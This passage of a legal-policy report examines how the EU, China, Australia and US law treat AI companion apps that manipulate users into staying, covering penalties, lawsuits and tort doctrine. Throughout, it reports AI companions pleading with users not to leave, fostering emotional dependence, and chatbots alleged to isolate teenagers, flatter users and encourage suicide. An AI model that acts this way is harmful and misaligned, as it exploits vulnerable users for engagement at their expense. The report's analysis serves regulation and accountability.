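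The proposal is more specific about social media. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes Article 9, which lists designs that encourage compulsive use by minors, including notifications meant to bring them back and mechanisms that take away benefits if they don't return regularly. Article 9 would cover a login streak on a video app but not the same streak in a companion app, which would break Article 14 only if it helped to simulate a relationship in a way likely to create dependence. Legislators could close this gap by extending Article 9 to companions.

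The second proposal, the Digital Fairness Act of November 11, would protect adults too. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

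Several clauses could apply to companions, although none is specifically about them:

- Article 10 would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. It has no requirement of significant harm. An operator might argue that a chatbot's reply is content rather than part of the interface, but in a companion app the conversation is most of what the user interacts with.
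- Article 3 would make clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that this writes an existing interpretation of consumer law into the text. A farewell that makes someone stay could therefore be an unfair practice even if she never spends money.
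- Article 5 would recognise that a consumer may be vulnerable because of a serious misfortune as well as her age or a disability. That could help a recently widowed adult, whom the American rules on engagement leave out.

The treatment of addictive features looks less useful for companions. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that users would be able to disable features such as endless scrolling. A switch works well for scrolling or notifications because the rest of the app works without them. Pleading comes from the same model that produces the rest of the conversation, so an operator would have to build and test a version of the companion that doesn't plead. If the operator can do that, there seems little reason to make users ask for it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, complains more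 broadly on behalf of the campaign group European Digital Rights that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.

She also cites the Commission's estimate that its measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. For most people, the harm from a manipulative goodbye is lost time, which largely doesn't count toward the AI Act's threshold of significant harm.

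Neither proposal is law. The Commission was still collecting feedback on the KIDS Act after publishing it, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, had taken a position on the Digital Fairness Act when it came out. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The Digital Services Act took 23 months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Digital Fairness Act would apply from late 2029. At the AI Act's pace, it would apply from early 2031.

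### China's rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on human-like AI on December 27, 2025, and took comments until January 25, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). The regulator and four other bodies, including the police ministry and the market regulator, adopted the final Measures on April 10, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The Measures took effect on July 15.

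The draft covered services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Providers could not design these services to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce addiction. They had to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were, and intervene when someone showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up had to remind the user to take a break. Minors needed a guardian's consent for emotional companionship. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) notes that the risks to elderly users were also a concern.

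The draft's exit clause was the most relevant to the goodnight message. It required providers of emotional companionship to offer a convenient way out and barred them from obstructing users, including adults, who chose to leave. When a user asked to stop, by pressing a button or typing a keyword, the service had to end promptly. This would rule out the lonely plea, and probably the teasing "one more thing" too, because the clause concerned whether the service stopped, not which emotion it played on.

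A tester could easily check whether a companion stops after a request to exit, but deciding what counts as a request is harder. "Goodnight" usually means the user is leaving, but someone who types "I should sleep soon" may want to talk for another ten minutes and would be annoyed if the companion shut down at once. A sensible reading of the requirement would let the companion send one neutral farewell and then wait.

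The five authorities could revise the draft before adopting it, so these clauses show what the regulator proposed and may differ from operators' current duties. Dependence remained an official concern after adoption. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists it among the risks that became more prominent as these services spread.

The duty to assess dependence reduces users' privacy, because a provider must analyse a user's moods and habits to know that she is growing dependent. The provider would need the same information to manipulate her effectively. The American advocates' People-First Chatbot Bill would instead restrict such profiling. An exit rule avoids this problem because it depends only on what the user has just typed.

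Chinese regulators also combine protecting users with controlling what chatbots may say. The draft banned obscenity, gambling and content that endangers national security. *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) lists national security among the aims of the final Measures. Another country could copy the exit clause without the content bans or the national security aim.

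### Speed, approval and cost

| | Australia | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Industry associations, or the Commissioner if their code fails | European Commission | Cyberspace Administration |
| Who approves | eSafety Commissioner | European Parliament and Council | Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies |
| Time taken | About 20 months from the notices to most duties | Nearly four years from the AI Act's proposal to its ban on manipulation | 200 days from draft to start |
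| Cost of a breach | Up to A$49.5 million | AI Act: up to €35 million or 7% of turnover; proposed Digital Fairness Act: up to 6% | In the draft: warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

Which penalty threatens a company most depends on its size and what else it sells. For a technology giant, 7% of worldwide turnover is far more than Australia's maximum of A$49.5 million. For a company that makes only AI companions, the Australian maximum could exceed a year's revenue, and it is in the same range as the winning bid for Character.AI's whole consumer platform. Suspension may be even worse for such a company, because it has nothing else to sell in that market.

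AEI's *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, says Australia is getting a reputation as "the fastest e-regulator in the world". China regulated companions about three times as fast as Australia. It held a 30-day consultation and no legislative vote, so few people had a chance to object. In Australia, the public and the companies had a say, but Parliament had none over the finished codes. The EU's procedure is the slowest and gives elected representatives the most control.

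Speed matters because operators can change tactics faster than legislators can ban them. In 2027, for example, companion apps might stop pleading with users to stay and start hinting that they have one more thing to say. Once in force, the Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add such designs to the Act's blacklist by delegated act. Parliament and the Council could object, but the EU wouldn't have to wait years for a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's authority to extend outright bans this way is likely to be disputed. The Australian Commissioner could ask for a new code at any time, but only about the kinds of material her Act covers, which don't include this tactic.

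## How do regulators and users enforce an open standard?

A duty to take reasonable measures has little effect until somebody brings a case. In the United States, a state attorney general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or, under some companion laws, an injured user can do so. The public cases so far rest mainly on general consumer protection law, because most companion laws don't apply until 2027. They consist of allegations and demands for information. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that a court had found a companion's engagement design illegal in any of them.

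### Who can bring a case

State consumer protection laws generally forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. These laws can cover chatbots without mentioning them, and an attorney general can usually seek a penalty for a first violation.

The FTC enforces a similar federal ban on deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

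The goodnight plea from the first section fits the first test better than the second. If an operator advertises that its companion never pressures anyone to stay, the plea contradicts the advertisement. The companion's claim to be lonely might itself be deceptive, although an adult who knows she is talking to software would struggle to argue that it misled her. A 15-year-old has a better argument, because the FTC judges a practice aimed at children from a child's point of view.

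Unfairness is harder to show. The FTC's 1980 policy statement accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, which fits a tactic that takes a minute of each user's time. But emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough under the statement, and an adult can avoid losing the minute by closing the app.

Some companion statutes include a private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for a regulator. (Families suing over deaths and serious injuries mostly rely on product liability and negligence instead.)

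| Law | Who may sue | Remedy | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Chatbot Safety Act | Attorney general, probably alone | Court order, civil penalty | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| New York's 2025 companion law | Attorney general | Court order, civil penalty | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | Court order, damages, legal fees | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher |
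| Oregon SB 1546 | Injured users | Damages | $1,000 per violation |
| Washington HB 2225 | Attorney general; people injured in their "business or property" | Court order, penalty, damages | Penalty of up to $7,500 per violation |
| FTC Act | FTC | Order to stop the practice | Usually no penalty for a first violation; over $50,000 for each breach of an order |

Users' right to sue is narrower than it seems. SB 243 has no rule on engagement tactics, so a Californian can use it to sue over a missing break reminder but not over an emotional plea from the companion. Washington does restrict such pleas, but its consumer protection law compensates only for harm to business or property. A subscription that a teenager bought to placate her companion might count, while lost sleep wouldn't. Oregon's law is the most useful of the three for suing over manipulative tactics, since it covers guilt-inducing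 replies to a goodbye and sets an amount that a user can claim without proving what her distress is worth in money.

### What a violation costs in Colorado

Published accounts of Colorado's penalty disagree because the figure changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The bill originally set the penalty at $1,000 per violation. The House's amended text of April 20, Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), set it at $5,000 and made each unlawful output a separate violation. A May 4 fiscal note, Colorado General Assembly's *HB 26-1263* (2026), still mentioned the $5,000.

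The legislature seems to have removed both provisions before the bill became law. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the enacted version, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), contains neither, and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's final fiscal note, *HB 26-1263* (2026), projects no revenue from penalties. The Senate probably removed them when it amended the bill on May 5 and May 8.

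That leaves the general penalty in the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which includes the Chatbot Safety Act. The penalty section, as reproduced by CounselStack, allows up to $20,000 per violation and counts a separate violation "with respect to each consumer or transaction involved". A 2019 act raised the maximum from $2,000, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act*. Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026), a press release from an advocacy group that backed the bill, also gives the $20,000 figure and adds that total liability has no cap.

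The general section also lets district attorneys sue. But ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes the attorney general's authority over Colorado's automated-decision law as exclusive. The chatbot duties are in the same part of the code, so the same limit probably applies to them.

### Counting by reply or by user

Suppose 10,000 Colorado teenagers use an AI companion. Each says goodbye once a day, and the companion responds to a random 1% of these goodbyes by pleading with the user to stay. Also suppose a court finds that the operator took no reasonable measures and imposes the maximum penalty.

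The number of pleas is 1% of all goodbyes. The chance that a particular teenager receives at least one plea in *n* days is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 26% after 30 days and 97% after a year.

| | After 30 days | After 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| Pleas sent | 3,000 | 36,500 |
| Teenagers who received at least one | about 2,600 | about 9,750 |
| House text: $5,000 per output | $15 million | $183 million |
| General law, counted by consumer: $20,000 each | $52 million | $195 million |
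| General law, if each reply is a "transaction": $20,000 each | $60 million | $730 million |

Under the general law, counting by plea and counting by consumer give similar totals after a month, because few teenagers have received more than one plea. Over a year the number of pleas grows twelvefold, but the number of affected teenagers cannot exceed 10,000. Once the operator is liable for a particular girl, pleading with her again does not increase the count by consumer, although repetition seems the most likely cause of harm to her.

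The difference is much larger if the pleas are concentrated. Suppose all 3,000 in the first month came from one possessive character with 300 users. The penalty would still be $15 million under the House text, but only $6 million if counted by consumer at $20,000 each. In general, the House version is harsher than the enacted one when affected users have received more than four pleas each on average, and more lenient when they have received fewer.

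An attorney general could try to raise the total by arguing that every exchange with a companion is a transaction, though the operator would reply that "transaction" means a purchase. She could also argue that the breach is the missing safeguard rather than the plea. Every teenager who used the companion would then count as a consumer "involved", even those who never received a plea, and the maximum would be $200 million from the first month. A judge could impose far less than any of these figures, since $20,000 is a ceiling. The House text set a flat $5,000.

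### What the public cases allege

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its founders on January 8, 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026), this was the first suit a state had brought over harm from a chatbot. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* explains that the suit combines consumer protection and product liability claims with a claim under a state privacy law that had taken effect that month.

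Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI makes strong but general allegations about engagement. The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* reports the allegation that the product manipulates users and "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions". Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) quotes an allegation that the chatbot exploits children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI* reports more specific allegations about missing age checks and weak filters for sexual and drug-related content, which are easier to prove than manipulation.

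Coleman wants at least $2,000 per violation, Legal Reader reports, and Character.AI responded that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chat for American minors. That response does not cover conversations before the ban. The company's bankruptcy may also limit what Kentucky can collect, because bankruptcy law generally lets a state continue a consumer protection suit but not collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process.

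Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) predicts that the suit will give other plaintiffs a model to follow and show legislators which chatbot behaviour to prohibit, whether or not Florida wins. Eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press, their central allegation is that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

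These claims mostly concern safety promises and dangerous replies, and the states can pursue them without first defining manipulative engagement. They need to show what OpenAI told the public and what ChatGPT did. OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", which compares it with its rivals. That could be true without answering the allegation, because the best protections in the industry may still be worse than what the company advertised.

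Attorneys general have also applied pressure without suing. In December 2025, 42 of them warned AI companies in a letter that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs may break consumer protection and children's privacy laws (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026, *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny*). The letter doesn't prove that any company broke the law, but a recipient will find it hard to argue later that nobody had raised the problem.

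The FTC's questions deal with engagement more directly than most of the lawsuits do. In September 2025 it ordered companies including Google, Character.AI, Meta, Snapchat and OpenAI to answer them, using a power to study an industry without accusing anyone. VanDruff and colleagues list the questions, including how the companies make money from engagement, how they test for harm after release, and what evidence supports their claims that a chatbot is suitable for minors. The answers about making money from engagement might show whether longer conversations are a side effect of a popular product or a target that employees work towards.

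In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Unlike the 2025 orders, they are part of an investigation of particular companies, but neither the orders nor the subpoenas are findings of a violation. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and Anthropic said the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models.

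The most direct public challenge to a companion's engagement design came in January 2025, when three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that its maker misled vulnerable people about the app's benefits and designed it to foster emotional dependence, partly by offering paid upgrades at emotionally charged moments. If documents showed that the company had timed its offers that way, the FTC would have a clearer case than it would over a companion pleading with a user to stay, because the user would have lost money. But anyone can send the FTC a complaint, and it doesn't have to act. An Italian regulator did find against Replika's maker and fine it, but on privacy grounds.

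### How an attorney general would prove a breach

Suppose that in autumn 2027 parents send Colorado's attorney general screenshots of an AI companion begging their children not to log off. The screenshots justify an investigation, but they don't show how often this happens or whether the operator took reasonable measures to prevent it. The office would need more evidence, and the Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules indicate where it would look.

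It would first have to show that the operator knew the users were minors or wilfully ignored the signs. Evidence under the draft includes complaints from parents, repeated mentions of a school grade, and tricks such as a sign-up form that automatically fills in an adult birth date.

The investigators can next compare the operator's promises with the screenshots. Suppose a help page says that the companion "will never pressure you to keep chatting". If the screenshots show otherwise, the investigators may have a deception case even if the operator's measures were otherwise reasonable. The draft's definition of a user complaint also covers reports that the chatbot broke the operator's own published policies, as well as reports of illegal behaviour. An operator could protect itself by promising nothing, but it would then have less to show parents who are choosing an app.

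The investigators would also request product plans, employee bonus criteria and the results of experiments on users. A plan to lengthen the average session by 10% doesn't prove much, because most apps have similar goals. The plan becomes important if the operator trained the model to meet that target. The Act covers "optimizing a response that simulates emotional dependence", so the state's best evidence would be a document showing that employees compared two versions of the companion, saw that one pleaded more and kept users longer, and chose it for that reason.

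An operator's test records are its best defence if it ran thousands of simulated goodbyes and fixed the problems it found, but they are the state's best evidence if it found pleas to stay in 5% of replies and released the model anyway. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that the company not test at all, but under the draft a lack of testing would also count against the operator.

Chat logs show what happened outside the laboratory. The state could take a random sample of 2,000 goodbyes from teenage accounts and have two people classify each reply without seeing the other's answers. If 160 of the replies were pleas, the rate would be 8%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. The same exercise could clear the operator if only two or three replies were pleas. (Colorado's draft lets an operator keep minors' data for the minimum time that a legal or safety obligation requires.)

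The office can run the same scripted goodbyes on competing apps, as De Freitas and colleagues did. The operator would point to the apps that responded with the most pleas to stay, such as PolyBuzz, and the state would point to Flourish, which had none.

The last piece of evidence is a timeline of complaints. If the first parent wrote in April, an employee marked the message as a known problem in May, and the operator changed nothing until the subpoena arrived in November, the state doesn't need an expert to explain the failure. This may be the state's most persuasive evidence, because a judge can recognise six months of inaction without deciding how a chatbot should end a conversation.

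In Colorado, an operator could win its case with a good record of testing and repairs. Under Hawaii's outright ban, that record would probably help only to reduce the penalty.

### How a settlement can write the standard

Many consumer protection cases end in a consent order, which is a settlement that a court or agency makes binding. The company usually admits no wrongdoing, but it accepts specific duties and faces penalties if it breaks them. The negotiators can use these duties to specify details that the legislature left open. For example, an order could require an operator to simulate 3,000 goodbyes from teenage users before each release, with no more than three pleas to stay, and to give the results to an outside assessor.

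The FTC has made rules for other industries through settlements with individual companies. The FTC Act doesn't mention data security, but for two decades the agency has settled with companies that lost customers' data and required them to adopt written security programmes and submit to outside assessments. Its 2022 settlement with Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, is a closer parallel to AI companions. The order required the company to switch off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers, although the federal children's privacy law covers only those under 13 and doesn't require chat to be off by default.

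A consent order binds only the company that signs it, but it influences others because their lawyers use it to predict what the regulator will ask for next, and because the regulator tends to reuse its wording. Once one operator has complied for a year with a limit on pleas to users, its competitors will also find it harder to argue that the limit is impossible to meet.

An order has to be worded more precisely than the statute it enforces. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required the company to make its data security reasonable without specifying how. Kentucky's request has a similar weakness. According to the Kentucky Lantern, Attorney General Russell Coleman wants the court to bar Character.AI from "false, misleading, deceptive, and/or unfair acts or practices" in its design and promotion. An order in those words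 would mostly repeat the law, and an engineer couldn't use it to decide whether a chatbot may say "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

Regulators can also obtain commitments when a company needs their approval for something else. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attorneys general of California and Delaware reminded OpenAI's board that its planned restructuring "is subject to review" while pressing it about chatbots and children. The attorneys general did not need to prove that ChatGPT had broken a consumer law to raise these concerns.

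Standards made by settlement have drawbacks. The parties negotiate in private, so researchers and users can't point out a mistake like the one in New York's memory rule. A company may accept a poor safeguard because it is cheaper than a trial, or a large company may accept an expensive one that its smaller competitors can't afford. No judge decides whether the law required the agreed terms. Colorado's rulemaking is better in that anyone could comment on the draft. Tobey and colleagues think that the final rules could become a reference point for courts and regulators in other states with similar statutes, which would give the parties to future settlements a published text to start from.

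By May 2026, four months after Kentucky sued, some chatbot companies had begun changing their policies and practices to prepare for possible investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). If enough of them make the same changes, an unproven complaint will have helped create an industry custom.

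## Does following industry practice protect a company sued for harm?

In an American injury suit, following industry custom helps an operator but doesn't fully protect it. If the operator shows that its companion behaves like its competitors' companions, the jury may treat that as evidence of reasonable care, but it may also decide that the whole industry was careless. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a jury verdict on a companion's engagement design. The best-known companion case ended in a settlement, most suits against OpenAI are at an early stage, and the most similar verdict is about social media.

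### What an injured user has to prove

To win a negligence case, an injured person must prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused an injury the law compensates. Industry practice matters mainly in deciding how much care was reasonable.

Under strict product liability, a seller is liable if a defect in its product injures someone, even if the seller was careful. The defect can be a dangerous design or a missing warning. Software companies often argue that they provide a service, because strict liability generally doesn't cover services.

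Both kinds of claim require an injury, and a small one, such as half an hour of lost sleep, is not worth a lawsuit. Private suits over chatbots therefore mostly concern deaths and severe mental illness, and manipulative engagement is usually only part of what the families allege.

### Two tugboats without working radios

The leading American case on industry custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), a federal appeals court decision. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale blew up the next day, and each tug lost a barge off New Jersey.

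The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but neither tug had a working radio receiver. The tugs' owner had not supplied any and had not checked the masters' own sets, which were broken. Only one coastal towing line equipped its tugs with receivers, so the owner could say it had followed common industry practice.

Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He accepted that "in most cases reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence", but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts therefore make the final decision about what care requires. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and without one, crews had no way to learn of some dangers.

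The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American case law that many judges follow, takes the same position. Following industry custom is evidence that a company was careful, but a jury can still find the company negligent. Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but doesn't prove it.

Custom can therefore also help the injured person. In *Trimarco v. Klein*, a 1982 case in OpenCasebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, a tenant hurt when the ordinary glass of his bathtub enclosure shattered presented evidence that shatterproof glass was becoming standard. New York's highest court held that this was enough for a jury to find the landlord negligent, but ordered a new trial for another reason.

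Courts defer more to custom in medicine, where the profession's normal practice usually sets the standard, but even there following it isn't always a defence. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a list of later cases that cite Hand's decision, includes *Helling v. Carey* (1974). In that case, Washington's supreme court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple pressure test for glaucoma, even though their profession didn't require it at that age. Few courts have followed that decision, but companion operators have a weaker claim to deference than doctors because they have no comparable training, licensing or body of practice.

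### If one competitor lets users leave

Suppose an AI companion pleads with a 15-year-old every night for a year, and her family sues after she stops sleeping and has a breakdown. Their lawyer cites Flourish, the app that sent no manipulative replies in the Harvard audit. Hand's reasoning helps the family, because he thought one towing line's use of radios was enough to show that the others were "too slack".

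Flourish proves that a companion can say goodbye without pleading, but an operator that didn't match it wasn't necessarily careless. The operator could argue that one supportive companion is easier to control than an app with millions of user-written characters.

The family may find a better comparison in the app's own replies. In the audit, Character.ai's companions answered nearly three-quarters of goodbyes without manipulation, so the app could already produce the safer reply. The operator would have to explain why the app couldn't do so more consistently.

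Hand's step from one careful company to a careless industry is too quick as a general rule, since a company might adopt an expensive precaution just to impress customers. The low cost of a radio and the size of the danger are stronger reasons for his decision. In a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, he expressed this trade-off as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

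where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose an operator has 100,000 teenage users and could eliminate the pleas for $200,000 a year, and that a breakdown like the girl's does $500,000 of harm. If the pleas cause one such breakdown a year among those users, the expected loss is $500,000 a year, and the operator is negligent if it doesn't pay for the fix. If they cause one every ten years, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, and leaving the pleas in is reasonable by this test.

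The operator knows the burden of a safeguard (B) fairly well, but nobody knows the probability of harm (P). The experiments on manipulative farewells measured how long adults kept chatting and how many messages they sent, but didn't measure breakdowns in teenagers. Juries don't usually calculate the formula, but it helps explain why a cheap safeguard is easier to demand than an expensive one when the evidence of harm is thin.

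In a product liability case, the family might have to show a "reasonable alternative design". Under the *Restatement*'s test, a design is defective if such an alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The obvious alternative is the same companion with neutral farewells. That version doesn't have to be on sale already, as long as an expert can show that it would work without spoiling the product.

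Some states require less of plaintiffs. In California, a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Alternatively, she can show that its design caused her injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's supreme court declined in 2015 to require plaintiffs to prove that an alternative design existed. Citing Flourish as an alternative design would help a family persuade a jury in either state, but the family might win without it.

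### If every companion pleads

If no operator had a safeguard against pleas, Hand's rule would still apply. He wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

But a practice that everyone follows can still be good evidence for the defence. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver argued that his pickup truck was defective because stability control was not standard equipment. Toyota, which won the case, showed that its competitors didn't make it standard on their pickups either. California's supreme court held that a jury in a strict liability case may hear such evidence if it is relevant to the design's risks and benefits, but not as proof that the manufacturer acted reasonably.

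An operator could make the same argument, but it would be less convincing as a defense of companions that plead with users to keep talking. Competitors may all leave out a safety feature because it costs too much or makes the product worse, but they may all use pleas because pleas keep some users talking. Custom is weak evidence of the right balance between cost and safety if companies profit from the risk and users bear it. A court should therefore ask why a practice is common before giving it much weight.

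Lawyers sometimes use "state of the art" to mean industry custom, but in its stricter sense the defence is that nobody could have known about the danger, or prevented it, with the science and technology available at the time. An operator could plausibly argue this about conversations in early 2023. The argument would be much harder to make about conversations after the Harvard researchers published their audit in 2025, because any operator can now repeat the test on its own app. Each new model also gives the operator another chance to fix the problem, so it can't rely forever on what people knew when the app launched.

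Obeying a statute usually isn't a complete defence either, because courts treat most safety laws as minimum requirements. An operator could show a Californian teenager every break reminder that SB 243 requires and still be negligent in how its companion responds when she says goodnight. The law's purpose matters too. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand found that a federal statute on radio transmitters for calling help was irrelevant to whether tugs needed receivers for weather forecasts. A rule on age checks is similarly irrelevant to how a companion responds when a user says goodbye.

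Some states give compliance more weight. Florida presumes that a product isn't defective if it met government safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, but a plaintiff can rebut the presumption.

Violating a statute can hurt a company in court more than complying with one helps it. In many states, a violation counts as negligence in itself (negligence per se) if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm. More state companion laws take effect in January 2027, and families may then try to use the clauses on guilt and loneliness to prove negligence, even where a statute doesn't let them sue under it directly.

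### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known suit over an AI companion began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations, which Judge Anne Conway had to assume were true when deciding the companies' request to dismiss the case.

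Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He mainly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. One character asked him to stay faithful to her. He grew withdrawn, quit his basketball team and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without her. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was the cause.

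In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and told the character that he could come "home" to her right then. She urged him to, and he died by suicide moments later.

Garcia's claims included product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. On May 21, 2025, Conway dismissed the emotional distress claim and let most of the rest proceed, including claims against Google as a supplier of technology for the app.

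She treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions" within it. The alleged defects included missing age checks, characters with human mannerisms and no way to exclude indecent content.

This distinction is hard to apply to a companion's plea. The words "I'll be so lonely without you" look like expression, but a decision to train the model for longer sessions without ever testing its farewells looks like design. Conway reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", which would help a family that sued over pleas. But a broad reading of that reasoning could make almost any bad reply a design defect, because every reply depends on how the company built the system.

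Conway found that Garcia's negligence claim adequately alleged a duty of care. She based the duty on the foreseeable risk the companies created by releasing the app and on their ability to control that risk. She did not decide what precautions would have been enough, or whether other companies' practices mattered.

The companies also argued that the First Amendment barred the claims because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She found that the companies had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining how a language model's words express ideas as those media do. She also drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves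 a decision to an AI system.

The ruling left open whether chatbot output is speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, called the analysis "cursory". The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope" about how such cases will end.

Garcia's case won't settle that. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it, along with several similar suits, on confidential terms.

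### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the suits that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes it as the first suit of its kind against the company. The Raines allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" and systematically isolated Adam from the people close to him. Washington and Connecticut laws list isolation as a manipulative technique, but the Raines have to prove their case under general injury law.

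In November 2025, six adults and one teenager, or their families, filed seven more suits. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to Fortune (2025). Such warnings would matter more to a jury than a comparison with competitors, because a company that knew its product was dangerous gains little by showing that its rivals took the same risk.

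In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the Superior Court of California grouped the Raines' case with others over the family's objection, which lets one judge handle the questions the cases share. The group had 12 cases in June. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes a breakdown of eight of them. Five concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involve minors. The suits therefore test protections for adults, whom the state rules on engagement mostly don't cover.

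By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newest, the father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and made dark statements designed to deepen his son's engagement. This is close to an allegation of manipulative engagement, although the suit also concerns how ChatGPT responded when the boy talked about suicide.

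OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would defeat the strict liability claims. The families say it is a product, and that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety made it defective. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families can still sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the company was careless, and industry custom would matter more.

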